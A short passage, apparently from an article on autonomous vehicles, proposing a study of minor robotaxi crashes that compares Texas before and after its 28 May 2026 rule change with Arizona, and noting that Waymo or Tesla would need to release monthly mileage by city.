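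Minor crashes are frequent enough to study sooner. A fair test would follow one company's cars, running the same software on similar streets, before and after a state changed its rules. Researchers could use the Texas rule change of 28 May 2026, with Arizona, which has had its driverless law since 2021, as the comparison. They would need Waymo or Tesla to release monthly mileage by city, because neither state's robotaxi law requires it.
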